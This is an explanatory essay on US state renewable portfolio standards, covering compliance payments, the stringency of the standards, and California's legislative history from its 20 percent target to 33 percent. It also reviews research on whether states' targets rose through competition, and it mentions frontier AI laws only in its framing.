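# State renewable portfolio standards as a case of competitive ratcheting, and what they suggest for frontier AI laws

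## How a renewable portfolio standard works, and what a competitive ratchet would be

A renewable portfolio standard (RPS) is a law that requires electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of the electricity they sell from renewable sources, such as wind, solar and geothermal power. The United States has no national standard. States write their own, and many have raised the required share several times. California required 20 percent in a 2002 law and 60 percent in a 2018 law, which also set a goal of 100 percent zero-carbon electricity by 2045. *U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards* (Barbose 2026), an annual survey from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, lists 27 states and the District of Columbia as having an RPS in April 2026. Sixteen states had a clean electricity standard (CES), a similar law that allows more types of energy sources, and most of those states also had an RPS.

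A few states have now passed laws on the companies that train the most capable AI models, often called frontier AI. Whether it is reasonable to expect those laws to tighten in the same way depends on why the electricity targets rose. States may have pushed one another to raise their targets, or each may have had its own reasons.

### Who owes what, and by when

The duty usually falls on the company that sells power to the final customer, not on the power plant. California calls these companies retail sellers. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates them, lists investor-owned utilities, community choice aggregators (local programs that buy power for a city's residents) and electric service providers, which compete for customers. City-owned utilities have a parallel duty, according to the California Legislature's digest of the 2018 bill. Some other states set a lower percentage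 for certain suppliers or exempt them.

Each legislature also decides what counts as renewable. Many states, for example, exclude large old dams but accept small new ones (Lawson 2020, *Electricity Portfolio Standards*, a report for Congress). A legislature can reserve part of the target for one source (a carve-out), or give a favored source more than one credit per unit of output (a multiplier). Carve-outs for solar or other small-scale generation are typically 1 to 5 percent of sales, and often only plants inside the state qualify.

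Targets rise in steps. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations set suppliers' target at 1 percent in 2003 and raised it to 16 percent by 2020. The target is 30 percent for 2026 and 40 percent for 2030, after which it rises one point a year indefinitely unless the law changes. The steps have also grown larger. After a 2021 act, the Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources proposed raising the yearly increase from two points to three for 2025 to 2029, and the current schedule includes that change.

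California instead sets one total for several years. For 2017 to 2020, a retail seller had to obtain renewable electricity equal to the sum of 27 percent of its 2017 sales, 29 percent of its 2018 sales, 31 percent of its 2019 sales and 33 percent of its 2020 sales (Atamturk, 2024, *Decision on Motions for Waiver of Renewables Portfolio Standard Program Requirement*). The statute requires no particular quantity in any single intervening year (copy published by Counsel Stack), so a seller that runs short in 2018 can make it up in 2020.

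### Certificates and the price of not having them

No one can trace electricity from a particular plant to a particular customer, so states track renewable power with renewable energy certificates (RECs). A registry issues one certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) an eligible plant generates. The plant's owner sells the certificate with or without the power, and the supplier that ends up with it "retires" it, taking it out of circulation so that no one else can claim the same megawatt-hour. California limits suppliers' use of certificates sold without the power.

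A supplier with more certificates than it needs can usually bank the surplus for a later year. Banking helps suppliers meet their targets when a project is late. It also lets a supplier meet this year's target with electricity generated in an earlier year, and Barbose reports that some utilities have relied on such stockpiles.

A retail seller with 10 million MWh of annual sales and a 20 percent target needs 2 million certificates. If it holds only 1.8 million, in many states it can cover the gap with an alternative compliance payment (ACP), a fixed fee for each missing certificate, and paying it counts as legal compliance. At $40 each, the 200,000 missing certificates would cost the seller $8 million. Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources' *Notices and Updates* lists $40 as the 2026 rate for the state's main class of renewables.

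This has a consequence that is easy to miss if one looks only at the percentages. No sensible supplier will give $45 for a certificate when the state will accept $40 in its place. Climate Policy Initiative's *Limiting the Cost of Renewables* (2012) accordingly describes the payment as a de facto ceiling on the certificate price. The most the rule can cost, for each MWh sold, is then the target multiplied by the payment:

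maximum cost per MWh sold = target share × compliance payment

If the requirement is 20 percent and the fee is $40 per MWh, compliance costs a supplier at most $8 per MWh it sells. At 60 percent the maximum is $24, however expensive renewable power turns out to be. If a new wind farm needs more than $40 per MWh on top of what it earns from selling its power, suppliers will pay the state the fee and the wind farm won't be built.

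Something like this happens in practice. Delaware and Maryland have large shortfalls, which Barbose attributes to their having lower payments than other states in the region. In New England, certificates have traded near $40 over the past year, just under the payment in the larger states.

In Massachusetts, the target nearly doubled between 2020 and 2026, but the ceiling on what suppliers pay per MWh sold barely moved. In 2020 the target was 16 percent and the payment was $71.57, so the formula gives a ceiling of about $11.45. By 2023 the target was 22 percent, but the state had cut the payment to $40, which lowered the ceiling to $8.80. In 2026, with a 30 percent target, it is $12. The true ceiling is higher in each of these years because the percentages include solar carve-outs with much larger payments, though those payments also fell. A lower ceiling doesn't necessarily weaken the rule,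 since $40 may buy what used to take $70 if renewables get cheaper. But the percentages alone greatly overstate how much the rule tightened for suppliers.

States whose utilities remain regulated monopolies tend to limit costs in other ways, for example with a cap on how much the standard may add to customers' rates.

California has no pay-instead option. A seller that falls short faces a penalty of $50 per missing certificate, which an investor-owned utility cannot pass on to its customers. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Implementing Senate Bill 350 Provision on Penalties and Waivers* (2018) rejected a proposal from competitive suppliers to lower the penalty to $30, because paying might then be cheaper than complying. But it kept a cap on the total penalty, which for a large utility is $25 million a year from 2021 on. If the seller in the example were a large Californian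 utility, it would reach that cap at 500,000 missing certificates, or 5 percent of its sales, and any further shortfall would add nothing to the bill. The capped penalty works out to $2.50 per MWh sold, much less than the $24 above. Presumably the rule gets its force from the fact that shareholders bear the penalty and from the commission's separate powers to punish severe or chronic violations, which a consumer group and a coalition of utility unions pointed out in the same proceeding.

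California's commission must also grant a waiver to a seller that shows its shortfall was caused by something beyond its control, such as inadequate transmission lines, delayed projects, or an unforeseen jump in demand from electric vehicles. Officials have some discretion even where no waiver applies. In 2024 the commission's staff found that CleanPowerSF, San Francisco's public power program, had left a mandatory clause out of a contract. They disqualified the certificates from that contract, which left the program 200,218 certificates short, and assessed a penalty of $10,010,909. In a proposed decision, Atamturk, an administrative law judge at the commission, found that the certificates were genuine and the omission harmless, and cut the penalty to $500.

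### Clean electricity standards

A CES works the same way but typically also counts nuclear power and fossil-fuel plants that capture their carbon, and often large dams. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Energy Standards* (2021) notes that no universal definition of "clean" exists. DSIRE's *Renewable & Clean Energy Standards* (2026), a map from a widely used database of state energy policies, shows 13 states with a CES and six more with clean energy goals, while Barbose counts 16 with a CES. Barbose's count is probably higher partly because it includes Colorado, Nevada, North Carolina and Oregon, whose laws set a percentage cut in the power sector's emissions.

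The longer list matters because many of the plants on it already exist. Barbose projects that growth in RPS demand will require a nearly equal amount of new supply, while existing plants, mainly nuclear and large hydropower, could meet roughly half of the growth in CES demand. A 100 percent clean target therefore differs from a 60 percent renewable target in how much existing plants can contribute, as well as in size.

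Massachusetts runs both kinds of standard at once. Its CES rises from 16 percent in 2018 to 60 percent in 2030, or to 90 percent counting a separate tier for existing hydropower and nuclear plants, according to Clean Air Task Force's *Massachusetts Clean Energy Standard and Renewable Energy Portfolio Standard* (2025). Suppliers pay $10 for each missing certificate in the existing-plant tier, compared with $35 in the main part of the CES, so the tier adds 30 points to the 2030 target but puts much less pressure on suppliers.

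### Headline percentage and stringency

Ideally, we would compare states by stringency, which is how much a rule requires beyond what the company would have done anyway. Measuring it starts with subtracting existing renewable supply from the target. Georgia Tech's *Renewable Energy Policies Provide Benefits Across State Lines* gives the example of two states with a 30 percent target, one of which already gets 25 percent of its power from renewables and the other 10 percent. A seller with 10 million MWh of sales would have to find another 500,000 MWh in the first state and another 2 million MWh in the second.

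Even this is an approximation, because some of the new supply would have been added without the law. Texas, for example, reached its final target in 2008, seven years early, so the supply it has added since then can't be credited directly to the requirement.

The other adjustments depend on the details of each law. A target of 60 percent by 2030 is more demanding than the same target by 2045. If a state exempts a quarter of its electricity sales, a 60 percent target requires only 45 percent of total sales to be renewable. Stringency also depends on eligibility rules and enforcement, since a high target with generous waivers may be less demanding than a modest one without them. Yin and Powers (2010), in *Do state renewable portfolio standards promote in-state renewable generation*, built a measure of stringency that accounts for such design features. The journal article *Renewable Portfolio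 Standards* argues for counting in required megawatt-hours, because the laws are meant to change the amount of generation but are mostly written in percentages.

Lawson observes that design choices that lower the cost of a standard generally also reduce its effect on the power mix. A legislature can therefore raise the required percentage and offset some of the increase with such choices in the same bill. A list of rising percentages is a starting point for judging whether states made their rules stricter, but it will tend to overstate how much stricter they became.

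### Three explanations for rising targets

Suppose that a dozen states raise their targets within a few years, and that the increases are real. Why would they do it?

States might be competing. A governor may want to attract a turbine factory or lead the greenest state, so when another state raises its target to 50 percent, hers goes to 60. This is a competitive ratchet, in which one state's increase causes another to match or exceed it. If this explanation is right, we would expect states to raise their targets after other states do, especially states their legislatures regard as rivals. We would also expect a state to keep its target unchanged when its rivals do, even if its own solar industry has been booming.

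An internal ratchet can work within a single state, without any influence from others. A modest first target creates work for developers, installers and construction crews, and the people who benefit lobby for a higher one. If this explains the increases, they should follow growth in the number of beneficiaries within a state. States with the most beneficiaries should raise their targets first, and what their neighbors do should make little difference.

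The states might instead be responding in parallel to the same outside event, such as a fall in the price of solar panels or a new federal tax credit. Increases should then cluster when costs drop, with no consistent leader. The new targets may also not be very stringent. *Renewable Portfolio Standards* raises the possibility that politicians write into law what they expect to happen anyway, and take the credit. The article discusses this as a source of inflated estimates of what the laws achieve, but it is equally a problem for anyone using the targets to measure ambition.

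When several states raise their targets around the same time, the timing is little evidence of competition, because it fits about equally well with states responding separately to the same conditions. Stronger evidence would be a state that raised its target soon after a rival did, when neither its own industry nor its costs had changed. Legislators citing another state's target as their reason is weak evidence, since someone who already wanted a higher target would naturally mention California.

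The explanations can also be hard to tell apart. Suppliers in neighboring states often buy certificates from a common pool, so one state's target affects prices in the others. Mid-Atlantic certificate prices fell by about $10 in 2025, to around $25, and Barbose attributes part of the fall to New Jersey's decision to freeze its target for a year. If New Jersey raised its target instead, certificate prices would rise and enrich wind farm owners in the surrounding states, who could then lobby their own legislatures for higher targets. That would look like an internal ratchet, even though it began in another state. The same increase would also make the neighbors' existing targets more expensive to meet, which would give them a reason not to raise their own.

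All of this concerns how targets rise, but a ratchet is also supposed to keep them from falling when conditions become unfavorable. An escalator raises targets only while conditions favor it, with costs falling, bills stable and a supportive party in power. The two look identical in good years. Yearly increases already written into a statute don't help distinguish them, since the Massachusetts percentage rises every January without a new vote. The evidence has to come from years when electricity bills jump or a hostile majority takes office.

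Some rollbacks are obvious. Arizona, for instance, has repealed its standard since the start of 2025. Others are harder to spot, because a state can leave its percentage unchanged while it lowers the compliance payment, expands the list of eligible sources or grants waivers more freely.

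## 1983 to 2011: the first standards and California's move from 20 to 33 percent

In 1983, Iowa became the first state to require its utilities to get some of their power from renewable sources. The design that states now use took shape in California in 1995, while the state was restructuring its electricity market. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ordered a "minimum renewables purchase requirement" that combined a set percentage for each supplier with tradable credits. Prasad and Munch, in *State-Level Renewable Electricity Policies and Reductions in Carbon Emissions*, name the American Wind Energy Association, a trade group, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, as early supporters. The legislature rejected the requirement in 1996 and chose instead to support renewables with a charge on electricity bills.

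Other states were more receptive. Massachusetts, Maine, Nevada, Arizona and Minnesota were among the early adopters, Iowa converted its older requirement into an RPS, and Texas adopted one in 1999 under Governor George W. Bush. Prasad and Munch think the design appealed to state governments because it required no state spending, and to suppliers because they could choose how to comply. They add that bipartisan coalitions often backed state energy laws, which escaped the partisan fights of national politics, perhaps because they drew less attention. The two governors they cite as pioneers of such laws, Bush and New Jersey's Christine Todd Whitman, are both Republicans.

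Low targets must have helped too. A requirement of a few percent adds little to anyone's bill, and no utility has to close a plant to meet it. Texas reached its final target seven years early, perhaps because the law started an industry or because developers would have built the wind farms anyway. Either way, the legislature hadn't asked very much of Texas utilities.

### California starts at 20 percent

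California began with a higher target, which won much less Republican support. The legislature returned to the idea after the state's electricity crisis, caused partly by volatile natural gas prices. A first bill passed the Senate in May 2001 but failed in an Assembly committee that September, according to Plural Policy's *SB 532*. The next year Byron Sher, a Democratic senator from Stanford, tried again with SB 1078. It required renewables to supply 20 percent of electricity sales by 2017, with their share rising by at least one percentage point a year until then. The statute listed stable prices, public health, new jobs and less imported fuel among its aims but did not yet mention greenhouse gases, according to the California Senate Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2011).

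Utility opposition held the bill up in the Assembly's energy committee, which passed it only after an amendment set the pace at one percentage point a year. By late August, Southern California Edison and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supported the bill, and the much smaller San Diego Gas & Electric had moved from opposed to neutral. The Los Angeles Times' *Renewable-Energy Bill Passed by Assembly* (2002) gave their renewable shares as 15, 12 and 1 percent respectively, which largely explains their positions. At one point a year from 2003, Edison would reach 20 percent in 2007 and PG&E in 2010, both well before the 2017 deadline. San Diego would still be at 16 percent in 2017, so it would have to move faster to meet the deadline.

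An internal ratchet needs an industry that lobbies for higher targets, but in 2002 most renewable power companies opposed the bill. They thought its procedures were too cumbersome, and they disliked having to pay prevailing wages, which typically follow union scales, to qualify for a subsidy. Environmental and consumer groups welcomed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Davis Signs Bill Boosting Clean Energy* (2002).

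The bill also protected utilities and their customers. Regulators would calculate a benchmark price from the long-term market cost of electricity, and a $135 million subsidy fund would cover the gap when a renewable contract cost more. The money came from the charge on customers' bills, the policy that legislators had preferred to a mandate in 1996. If the fund ran out, utilities did not have to buy any more renewable power. Martin (2006) explains in *An Overview of California's Renewable Portfolio Standard* that a supplier that fell short could carry forward up to 25 percent of its annual target for up to three years before it owed a penalty of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour ($50 per MWh). Today's penalty is the same. City-owned utilities only had to set their own standard, and no supplier had to go beyond 20 percent.

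Plural Policy's *SB 1078* gives the final votes as 55 to 23 in the Assembly and 24 to 11 in the Senate. Seven Assembly Republicans and no Senate Republicans voted for the bill, according to *Renewable Energy*, an online file on the law. Bill Leonard, a Republican Assembly member, called the bill welfare for the owners of wind farms and solar panels.

ILSR, a group that follows state energy laws, described the standard as the most stringent in the country so far and put California's renewable share at about 10 percent. Governor Gray Davis called it the most ambitious in the nation when he signed it. Consumer advocates had argued that it would protect customers from gas price spikes and restore the state's reputation as a clean energy leader. That appeal to reputation is the closest the coverage of the bill comes to a competitive motive, and nobody seems to have named a rival state to beat.

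### The same target, seven years sooner

In 2003, when the law was barely a year old, the CPUC, the California Energy Commission and the state's Power Authority pledged in their Energy Action Plan to reach 20 percent by 2010. A bill described in a legislative committee analysis (California Legislature, 2004) would have written the earlier date into law and extended the requirement to city-owned utilities. It evidently did not pass in that form, because the statutory deadline was still 2017 two years later. The CPUC believed it could impose the 2010 date without new legislation. Arnold Schwarzenegger, Davis's Republican successor as governor, had also endorsed 20 percent by 2010 and proposed going on to 33 percent by 2020. *Bill Analysis* (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2006) reports all of this as background to SB 107, which changed the statutory date.

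Joe Simitian, a coauthor of the 2002 law, wrote SB 107 with Don Perata and later wrote several 33 percent bills. The Sierra Club, the Union of Concerned Scientists and The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, supported SB 107. So did the Independent Energy Producers, a trade group whose members generated most of California's renewable power. PG&E, Edison and Sempra, the parent company of San Diego Gas & Electric, opposed it as of May 2005, when legislative staff last checked their positions.

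PG&E and Edison presumably minded the 2010 deadline because they were already falling behind, and a fixed date was more of a threat to them than a yearly increase with generous carry-forward rules. An increase of one point a year would have taken both to 20 percent by 2010, but they had not kept up that pace. PG&E had gone from 12 percent in 2002 to only 13, while Edison was at 18 percent and San Diego at 5.5. The staff analysis still expected two of the three utilities to meet the new deadline.

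The legislature passed the earlier date together with looser compliance rules. The CPUC had to allow for shortfalls caused by a lack of transmission lines if the utility had made all reasonable efforts to get the lines built. Suppliers could now have renewable power delivered anywhere in California, not just to the buyer's own service territory. New plants in other states could also count if they delivered their power to California, and the CPUC could let suppliers use certificates to comply. The Senate had approved an earlier version by 25 to 14, and the Assembly passed the amended bill by 51 to 28 on August 31, 2006. The California Legislature's *Current Bill Status* (2006) shows that it became law on September 26.

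That year the legislature also passed AB 32, which required the state to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2020. Supporters of a higher renewable target could then argue that the state needed it to comply with its own climate law.

### Why environmental groups fought Proposition 7

By 2008 a bill for 33 percent had stalled in the legislature. That year voters considered Proposition 7, which would have required 40 percent by 2020 and 50 percent by 2025. It would also have doubled the yearly increase to two percentage points and applied the standard to city-owned utilities. Peter Sperling, an Arizona billionaire, paid for almost all of the campaign, and Jim Gonzalez, a political consultant and former San Francisco supervisor, helped write the measure.

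Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 7 prompts a highly charged debate* (2008) put spending by the measure's backers at nearly $7.4 million and opposition spending by the parent companies of the three big utilities at nearly $28 million. The Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the League of Conservation Voters and the Union of Concerned Scientists also opposed the measure, as did the major renewable energy companies, both political parties and the state Chamber of Commerce. In Consumer Federation of California's *2 energy propositions flawed, critics say*, a representative of the renewable producers admitted that it was awkward to oppose an initiative for 50 percent renewables when his job was to promote them.

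The environmental groups objected to the measure's wording. One passage appeared to exclude plants smaller than 30 megawatts from the targets. That would have given utilities little reason to pay for rooftop solar panels on homes and warehouses, which were leading the growth of solar power at the time. The sponsors denied that the text meant this, and a county judge found both readings plausible.

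Another section of Proposition 7 would have moved some authority over transmission lines from the CPUC to the California Energy Commission. The Los Angeles Times editorial *No on Proposition 7* warned that both agencies would end up with the same powers, leading to confusion and lawsuits. This was a serious worry because a lack of transmission lines was already delaying wind and solar farms in California.

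Opponents also attacked the price rule. Utilities would have had to buy renewable power that cost up to 10 percent more than the market price. Existing law did not require them to pay more than the benchmark. Laura Wisland of the Union of Concerned Scientists expected developers to ask for the full 10 percent regardless of their costs. Gonzalez replied that any developer who did so would lose to a cheaper bidder. That is true only if there are enough bidders, and the CPUC later listed excess demand as one reason contract prices had risen in these years.

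A further clause made all of these problems worse by allowing only another ballot measure or a two-thirds vote of the legislature to amend Proposition 7. If a court did exclude small solar plants, a minority of legislators could block the repair. A two-thirds rule might appeal to someone who wants a ratchet because it makes a target hard to lower, but it also makes mistakes in the law hard to fix. Environmental groups preferred to leave the legislature free to revise the details.

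Gonzalez thought the other opponents were giving cover to utilities that didn't want to buy so much renewable power. But the environmental groups' objections to the drafting seem to have been sincere. Ralph Cavanagh of the NRDC said in The Christian Science Monitor's *With Prop. 7, California argues its energy future* that his organization would support the measure "if it did what it said", and the NRDC, the League of Conservation Voters and the Union of Concerned Scientists all backed the 33 percent law in 2011. S. David Freeman, a prominent environmentalist and former head of the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, disagreed with the groups. He thought the movement was wrong to wait when the climate was changing so fast.

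Gonzalez's suspicion is more plausible for the utilities. They were falling behind on a required increase of one percentage point a year, and Proposition 7 would have required two. However, it would also have lowered the penalties for missing a target, according to *California Voters' Rejection of Renewable Energy Initiative Benefits Renewable Energy Industry*, a note from the law firm Akin Gump. Its targets were the highest of any proposal in the period, but lower penalties would have given utilities less reason to meet them.

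In July, a Field Poll found that 63 percent of likely voters favored the measure, though few knew much about it. Voters rejected it in November, after months of television advertisements against it. *Renewable Energy Generation* (2008), the record in a library of California ballot measures, gives the result as 35.5 percent for and 64.5 percent against.

### 33 percent by executive order

The defeat was weak evidence about support for a higher target. Less than two weeks later, on November 17, 2008, Schwarzenegger signed Executive Order S-14-08, which set a target of 33 percent by 2020 and told state agencies to remove barriers to new projects. He presented draft legislation for the same target that day, according to NRDC's *Schwarzenegger Takes Action to Increase Renewable Energy in CA* (2008). The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed both the order and the draft legislation in *Gov. Schwarzenegger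 Reinvigorates Renewable Energy Development in California* (2008).

The utilities were not on track for 20 percent when he signed it. Akin Gump's *California Governor Signs Executive Order Expanding State's Renewable Energy Goals* (2008) reports that regulators mainly blamed a shortage of transmission lines and a complicated approval process. According to a newspaper article summarized on Senator Joe Simitian's *SB 107* page, renewables supplied 12 percent of all the electricity used in California in 2007, only about two points above the 2002 estimate.

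In September 2009, Democrats passed two bills to raise the final target to 33 percent. The main one, SB 14, passed the Assembly 49 to 28 and the Senate 22 to 13, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2010). But SB 14 also gave suppliers, who were about to miss the 20 percent target, three more years than existing law to meet it. The new deadline was the end of 2013, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

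Schwarzenegger vetoed both bills that October in a dispute over where the power would come from. The bills limited how much of the requirement utilities could meet with electricity from other states. Consumer and environmental groups had asked for the limits so that most of the plants and jobs would be in California. In his veto message on the companion bill, Schwarzenegger (2009) supported the 33 percent target but objected to the import limits and to new regulatory hurdles, which he said would make it costlier and harder to reach. The Independent Energy Producers had wanted a higher standard but opposed the bills. Their director said some provisions would threaten solar projects already underway (Williams 2009, *Schwarzenegger to veto renewable energy bills*). Republicans said the import restrictions could cost Californians as much as $10 billion a year, which Simitian called an exaggeration.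 Some of the utilities backed the bills (Lifsher 2009, *Schwarzenegger Orders More Renewable Energy His Way*).

States were competing for power plants. Hawaii required 40 percent by 2030, and Californian legislators could have made an issue of being behind it, but the bills failed over whether wind farms serving Californian customers would be built in California or in other western states. A state can compete for jobs in this way without raising its target.

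Schwarzenegger tried to get to 33 percent without the legislature. In September 2009 he directed the California Air Resources Board, which enforces the state's climate law, to write regulations requiring it. Darrell Steinberg, the Democratic leader of the Senate, complained in a statement released by Senator Joe Simitian (2009) that the governor had preferred a non-binding order to an enforceable law. The board adopted a regulation a year later, but by February 2011 it had not submitted the text for the legal review that would bring it into force. According to the Senate committee's analysis, most of the companies and agencies involved were frustrated. They saw the board as duplicating other regulators' work, and many doubted that investors would rely on a regulation. A new bill, SB 722, died on the Senate floor on the last day of the 2010 session.

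### The bargain of 2011

Simitian reintroduced SB 722 almost unchanged as SB X1-2. Supporters and opponents of the vetoed bill had spent 2010 working out a compromise on imports, which sorted renewable power into three categories. The most favored category was power from plants connected directly to a Californian grid or scheduled into one in real time. It had to make up at least 50 percent of what a supplier bought under new contracts through 2013, rising to 75 percent after 2016. Certificates sold without the electricity could cover up to 25 percent at first and 10 percent later. The third category, imports that relied on substitute power to smooth out delivery, could make up the rest. Out-of-state plants could qualify for the top category if they were connected or scheduled in this way, so the rules favored local plants without formally requiring them.

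The bill also bound the publicly owned utilities for the first time. They supplied about a quarter of the state's electricity, and their renewable shares ranged from zero to 61 percent. Most had voluntarily adopted a 20 percent goal, but some kept 2017 as their deadline when the legislature moved the state's to 2010. Their association asked to replace the bill's 20 percent average over 2011 to 2013 with a flat 20 percent by 2014, but the bill reached the Senate floor without that change.

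The bill gave investor-owned utilities some relief. It replaced the annual increase with three multi-year periods, because new plants tend to come online in clumps. It let a utility suspend its purchases if it hit a cost limit set by the CPUC, and directed the CPUC to waive penalties when delayed projects or missing transmission lines caused a shortfall. PG&E still opposed the bill unless amended. It wanted to bank surplus power from five-year contracts, where the bill required ten, and to merge two of the three categories. Neither Edison nor San Diego Gas & Electric was listed as an opponent.

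The renewable industry was now firmly in favor. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2011) listed First Solar, SunPower, Vestas, GE Energy and the Independent Energy Producers, which had fought the 2009 bills, among the supporters. Proponents promised 100,000 to 235,000 jobs. Most of the opponents represented electricity users, such as manufacturers, retailers and food processors. The oil industry and competitive electricity suppliers were also opposed. Opponents said that industrial customers already paid 53 percent more than the national average and that, with unemployment above 12 percent, California should not risk driving employers away.

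The bill passed the Senate 26 to 11 and the Assembly 55 to 19. Three Republican senators and four Republican Assembly members voted for it, and two Democratic senators voted against it, according to *California Renewable Energy Resources Act (SB X 1-2)*, a file on the law.

Two of those senators had changed sides since the earlier laws. Roderick Wright, a Democrat who had coauthored the 2002 standard, voted no and predicted that electricity bills would rise by 15 to 20 percent. Sharon Runner, a Republican, had voted against the 2010 deadline as an Assembly member in 2006. In 2011 she voted yes and predicted that many of the solar and wind jobs would go to the High Desert part of her district, where unemployment was high, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Senate OKs renewable energy bill* (2011). Runner's vote is what we would expect from an internal ratchet, although most of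 the jobs she cited were still to come.

### Whether California met the 2010 deadline

California's three large utilities missed the target of 20 percent by 2010. Together they got 17.0 percent of their electricity from renewables that year, according to CPUC's *RPS Status Report* (2011). Edison came close with 19.3 percent, while PG&E had 15.9 percent and San Diego Gas & Electric had 11.9 percent. They reached the target a year late, with 20.6 percent together and more than 20 percent each in 2011, according to the trade magazine T&D World.

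California struggled to get plants built. From 2002 to 2011 the CPUC approved 189 contracts for more than 17,000 megawatts of renewable capacity, but only 2,541 megawatts of new capacity had started operating by the end of 2011, a third of it that year. By then, CPUC staff assumed that 40 percent of new projects would fail.

Suppliers that missed the deadline were not automatically fined. In an August 2011 notice, the CPUC (2011) cited its flexible compliance rules, which let a supplier with an acceptable reason defer a deficit for up to three years. SB X1-2 then cancelled the earlier deficits of any supplier that had reached at least 14 percent in 2010, as CPUC's *Decision Setting Compliance Rules for the Renewables Portfolio Standard Program* (2012) explains. PG&E and Edison met that threshold, according to their reported figures, but San Diego did not. From 2011, suppliers had to average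 20 percent over three years, and the CPUC expected all three utilities to do so.

The law that raised the target to 33 percent by 2020 also excused most of the failure to reach 20 percent by 2010. Utilities instead had to average 20 percent from 2011 to 2013, so the target dates alone make California's requirements look stricter than they were.

### Announcements before laws, and increases before compliance

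Both times California increased its standard, agencies or the governor had announced the new target years before the legislature adopted it, and the large utilities had not yet reached the previous target when the legislature acted. The table gives each utility's renewable share around the time of enactment.

| Requirement | Announced | Enacted | PG&E | Edison | San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
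| 20% by 2017 | no earlier target | 2002 | 12% | 15% | 1% |
| 20% by 2010 | 2003 | 2006 | 13% | 18% | 5.5% |
| 33% by 2020 | proposed by 2006, ordered in 2008 | 2011 | 15.9% | 19.3% | 11.9% |

Announced targets did not always become law. The CPUC announced a requirement in 1995, and the legislature rejected it. The 33 percent target was under discussion from 2005, when a second Energy Action Plan examined it, according to a CPUC timeline. Four bills to enact it failed between 2007 and 2010. The announcements may, however, have ended dispute over the number itself. In 2011 the Senate committee wrote that there had been "little or no debate about the goal" in the two previous sessions, but great controversy over how to reach it and where the power should come from. Schwarzenegger's veto was consistent with that account, since he had already ordered the same target himself.

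The announcements may also have just recorded an existing agreement, since a Republican governor and a Democratic legislature both wanted 33 percent. If so, the order was a result of that agreement. The Air Resources Board's regulation is a more likely cause, because utilities that expected 33 percent to arrive by regulation had less to gain from blocking a statute, particularly one whose details they could negotiate.

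In both cases the legislature raised the target before anyone had met the last one, but it reduced the risk by softening the near-term rules in the same bill. When the Senate committee considered the 33 percent bill in early 2011, the investor-owned utilities already had enough generation under contract, approved or pending, to exceed the new target by 25 percent if every project went ahead, though many of the plants might never be built.

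Cheaper renewables do not explain well why California adopted the 33 percent target when it did. The average price in newly approved contracts rose from 5.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2003 to 13.3 cents in 2011. Part of the rise came from utilities turning to new plants after they had signed up the existing ones, and the figures are not adjusted for inflation. Some legislators may have expected prices to fall, because utilities had received a record volume of bids in 2009. But prices did not clearly drop until the bids of August 2011, which averaged about 30 percent less than those of 2009 and came after the target had become law.

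## 1996 to 2014: did states raise targets because other states did?

By 2009, 29 states and the District of Columbia had some form of renewable portfolio standard (RPS). In California, legislators debating renewable targets between 2001 and 2011 argued mostly about costs, imports and jobs, and other states' targets seem to have mattered little. But California's targets were usually among the highest, so it had few states to catch up with. States with lower targets had more reason to consider what others were doing.

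In a 2006 report, the political scientist Barry Rabe described the spread of these laws as a "race to the top", the reverse of the familiar worry that states competing for business will keep weakening their environmental rules. *Following in Footsteps or Marching Alone?* (Parinandi 2023) cites Rabe's work for the related idea that policies developed in one state could become models for other states and even for the federal government. Rabe was right about the direction, since states kept adopting standards and raising them, but his evidence for the cause came from case studies of individual states. It is hard to tell from a case study what officials would have done if another state had never acted, even when the study shows that they knew about that state's law or copied it.

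*Policy innovation and change* (Hoffer 2018), a doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University, combined case studies with statistical models. The case studies suggested that states influenced one another, but Hoffer warned readers to treat the models' results with some caution.

### How researchers test for influence

An event-history study treats each state in each year as a separate opportunity to adopt or amend an RPS. Berry, Laird and Stefes, in *Driving energy*, counted 62 occasions between 1994 and 2009 when a state did so. Fifty states over 16 years give 800 opportunities, so the average chance was about 8 percent a year. Researchers then estimate how that chance varies with a state's income, the party in power, or the number of bordering states that already have a standard. If states with several such neighbors act more often than otherwise similar states with none, that is evidence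 of influence. A paired-state version compares each state with every other state and tests whether the first state's law becomes more like the second's. This lets researchers check whether a state tends to copy states that border it or states that share its politics.

Both versions depend on the words "otherwise similar". Boehmke's *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (2009) dealt with an ambiguity in the paired-state method, since two states' laws can grow alike without either copying the other.

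### Neighbors and the first law

Researchers disagree about whether neighbors influenced even a state's decision to pass its first law. According to the literature review by Berry and colleagues, Chandler (2009) and Wiener and Koontz (2010) found that a state was much more likely to support renewables if its neighbors did. Matisoff (2008) argued that neighboring states tend to have similar economies, politics, wind and sunshine. When he accounted for these similarities, the influence of neighbors looked spurious.

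In 1994, Minnesota became the second state with a standard, after neighboring Iowa. Minnesota's legislators may have followed Iowa's. But both states are windy and have plenty of farmland for turbines, so Minnesota might have acted at about the same time even if Iowa had done nothing.

Lyon and Yin (2010) found that states with Democratic legislatures were more likely to adopt a standard, while those with high unemployment or a heavy dependence on natural gas were less likely. These findings don't rule out influence from neighboring states, but researchers have to control for such in-state factors before attributing adoption to that influence.

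Even if states did influence each other, they may not have been competing. Matisoff and Edwards name both possibilities in the title of their 2014 article, *Kindred Spirits or Intergovernmental Competition?* A legislature might copy a similar state because a tested law is less work to write and less likely to fail. It would not need to beat the other state and might be content with a lower target.

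### Adopting, redesigning and amending

Most early studies dropped a state from the data as soon as it adopted an RPS. They could help explain why California passed a 20 percent target, but not why it later raised it to 33 percent, which is the decision that matters for a ratchet.

In *Adoption, reinvention and amendment of renewable portfolio standards in the American states*, Carley, Nicholson-Crotty and Miller (2016) used data from 1996 to 2009 to study three state decisions separately: adopting a standard, "reinventing" it by departing from the design other states use, and amending it later. They expected geographical neighbors to matter most for adoption, ideologically similar states to matter for reinvention, and conditions inside the state to be decisive for amendment.

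Their results broadly fit this. Policymakers appeared to imitate other states when they adopted a standard or chose its design. When they amended one, influences from within the state were stronger than those from outside it.

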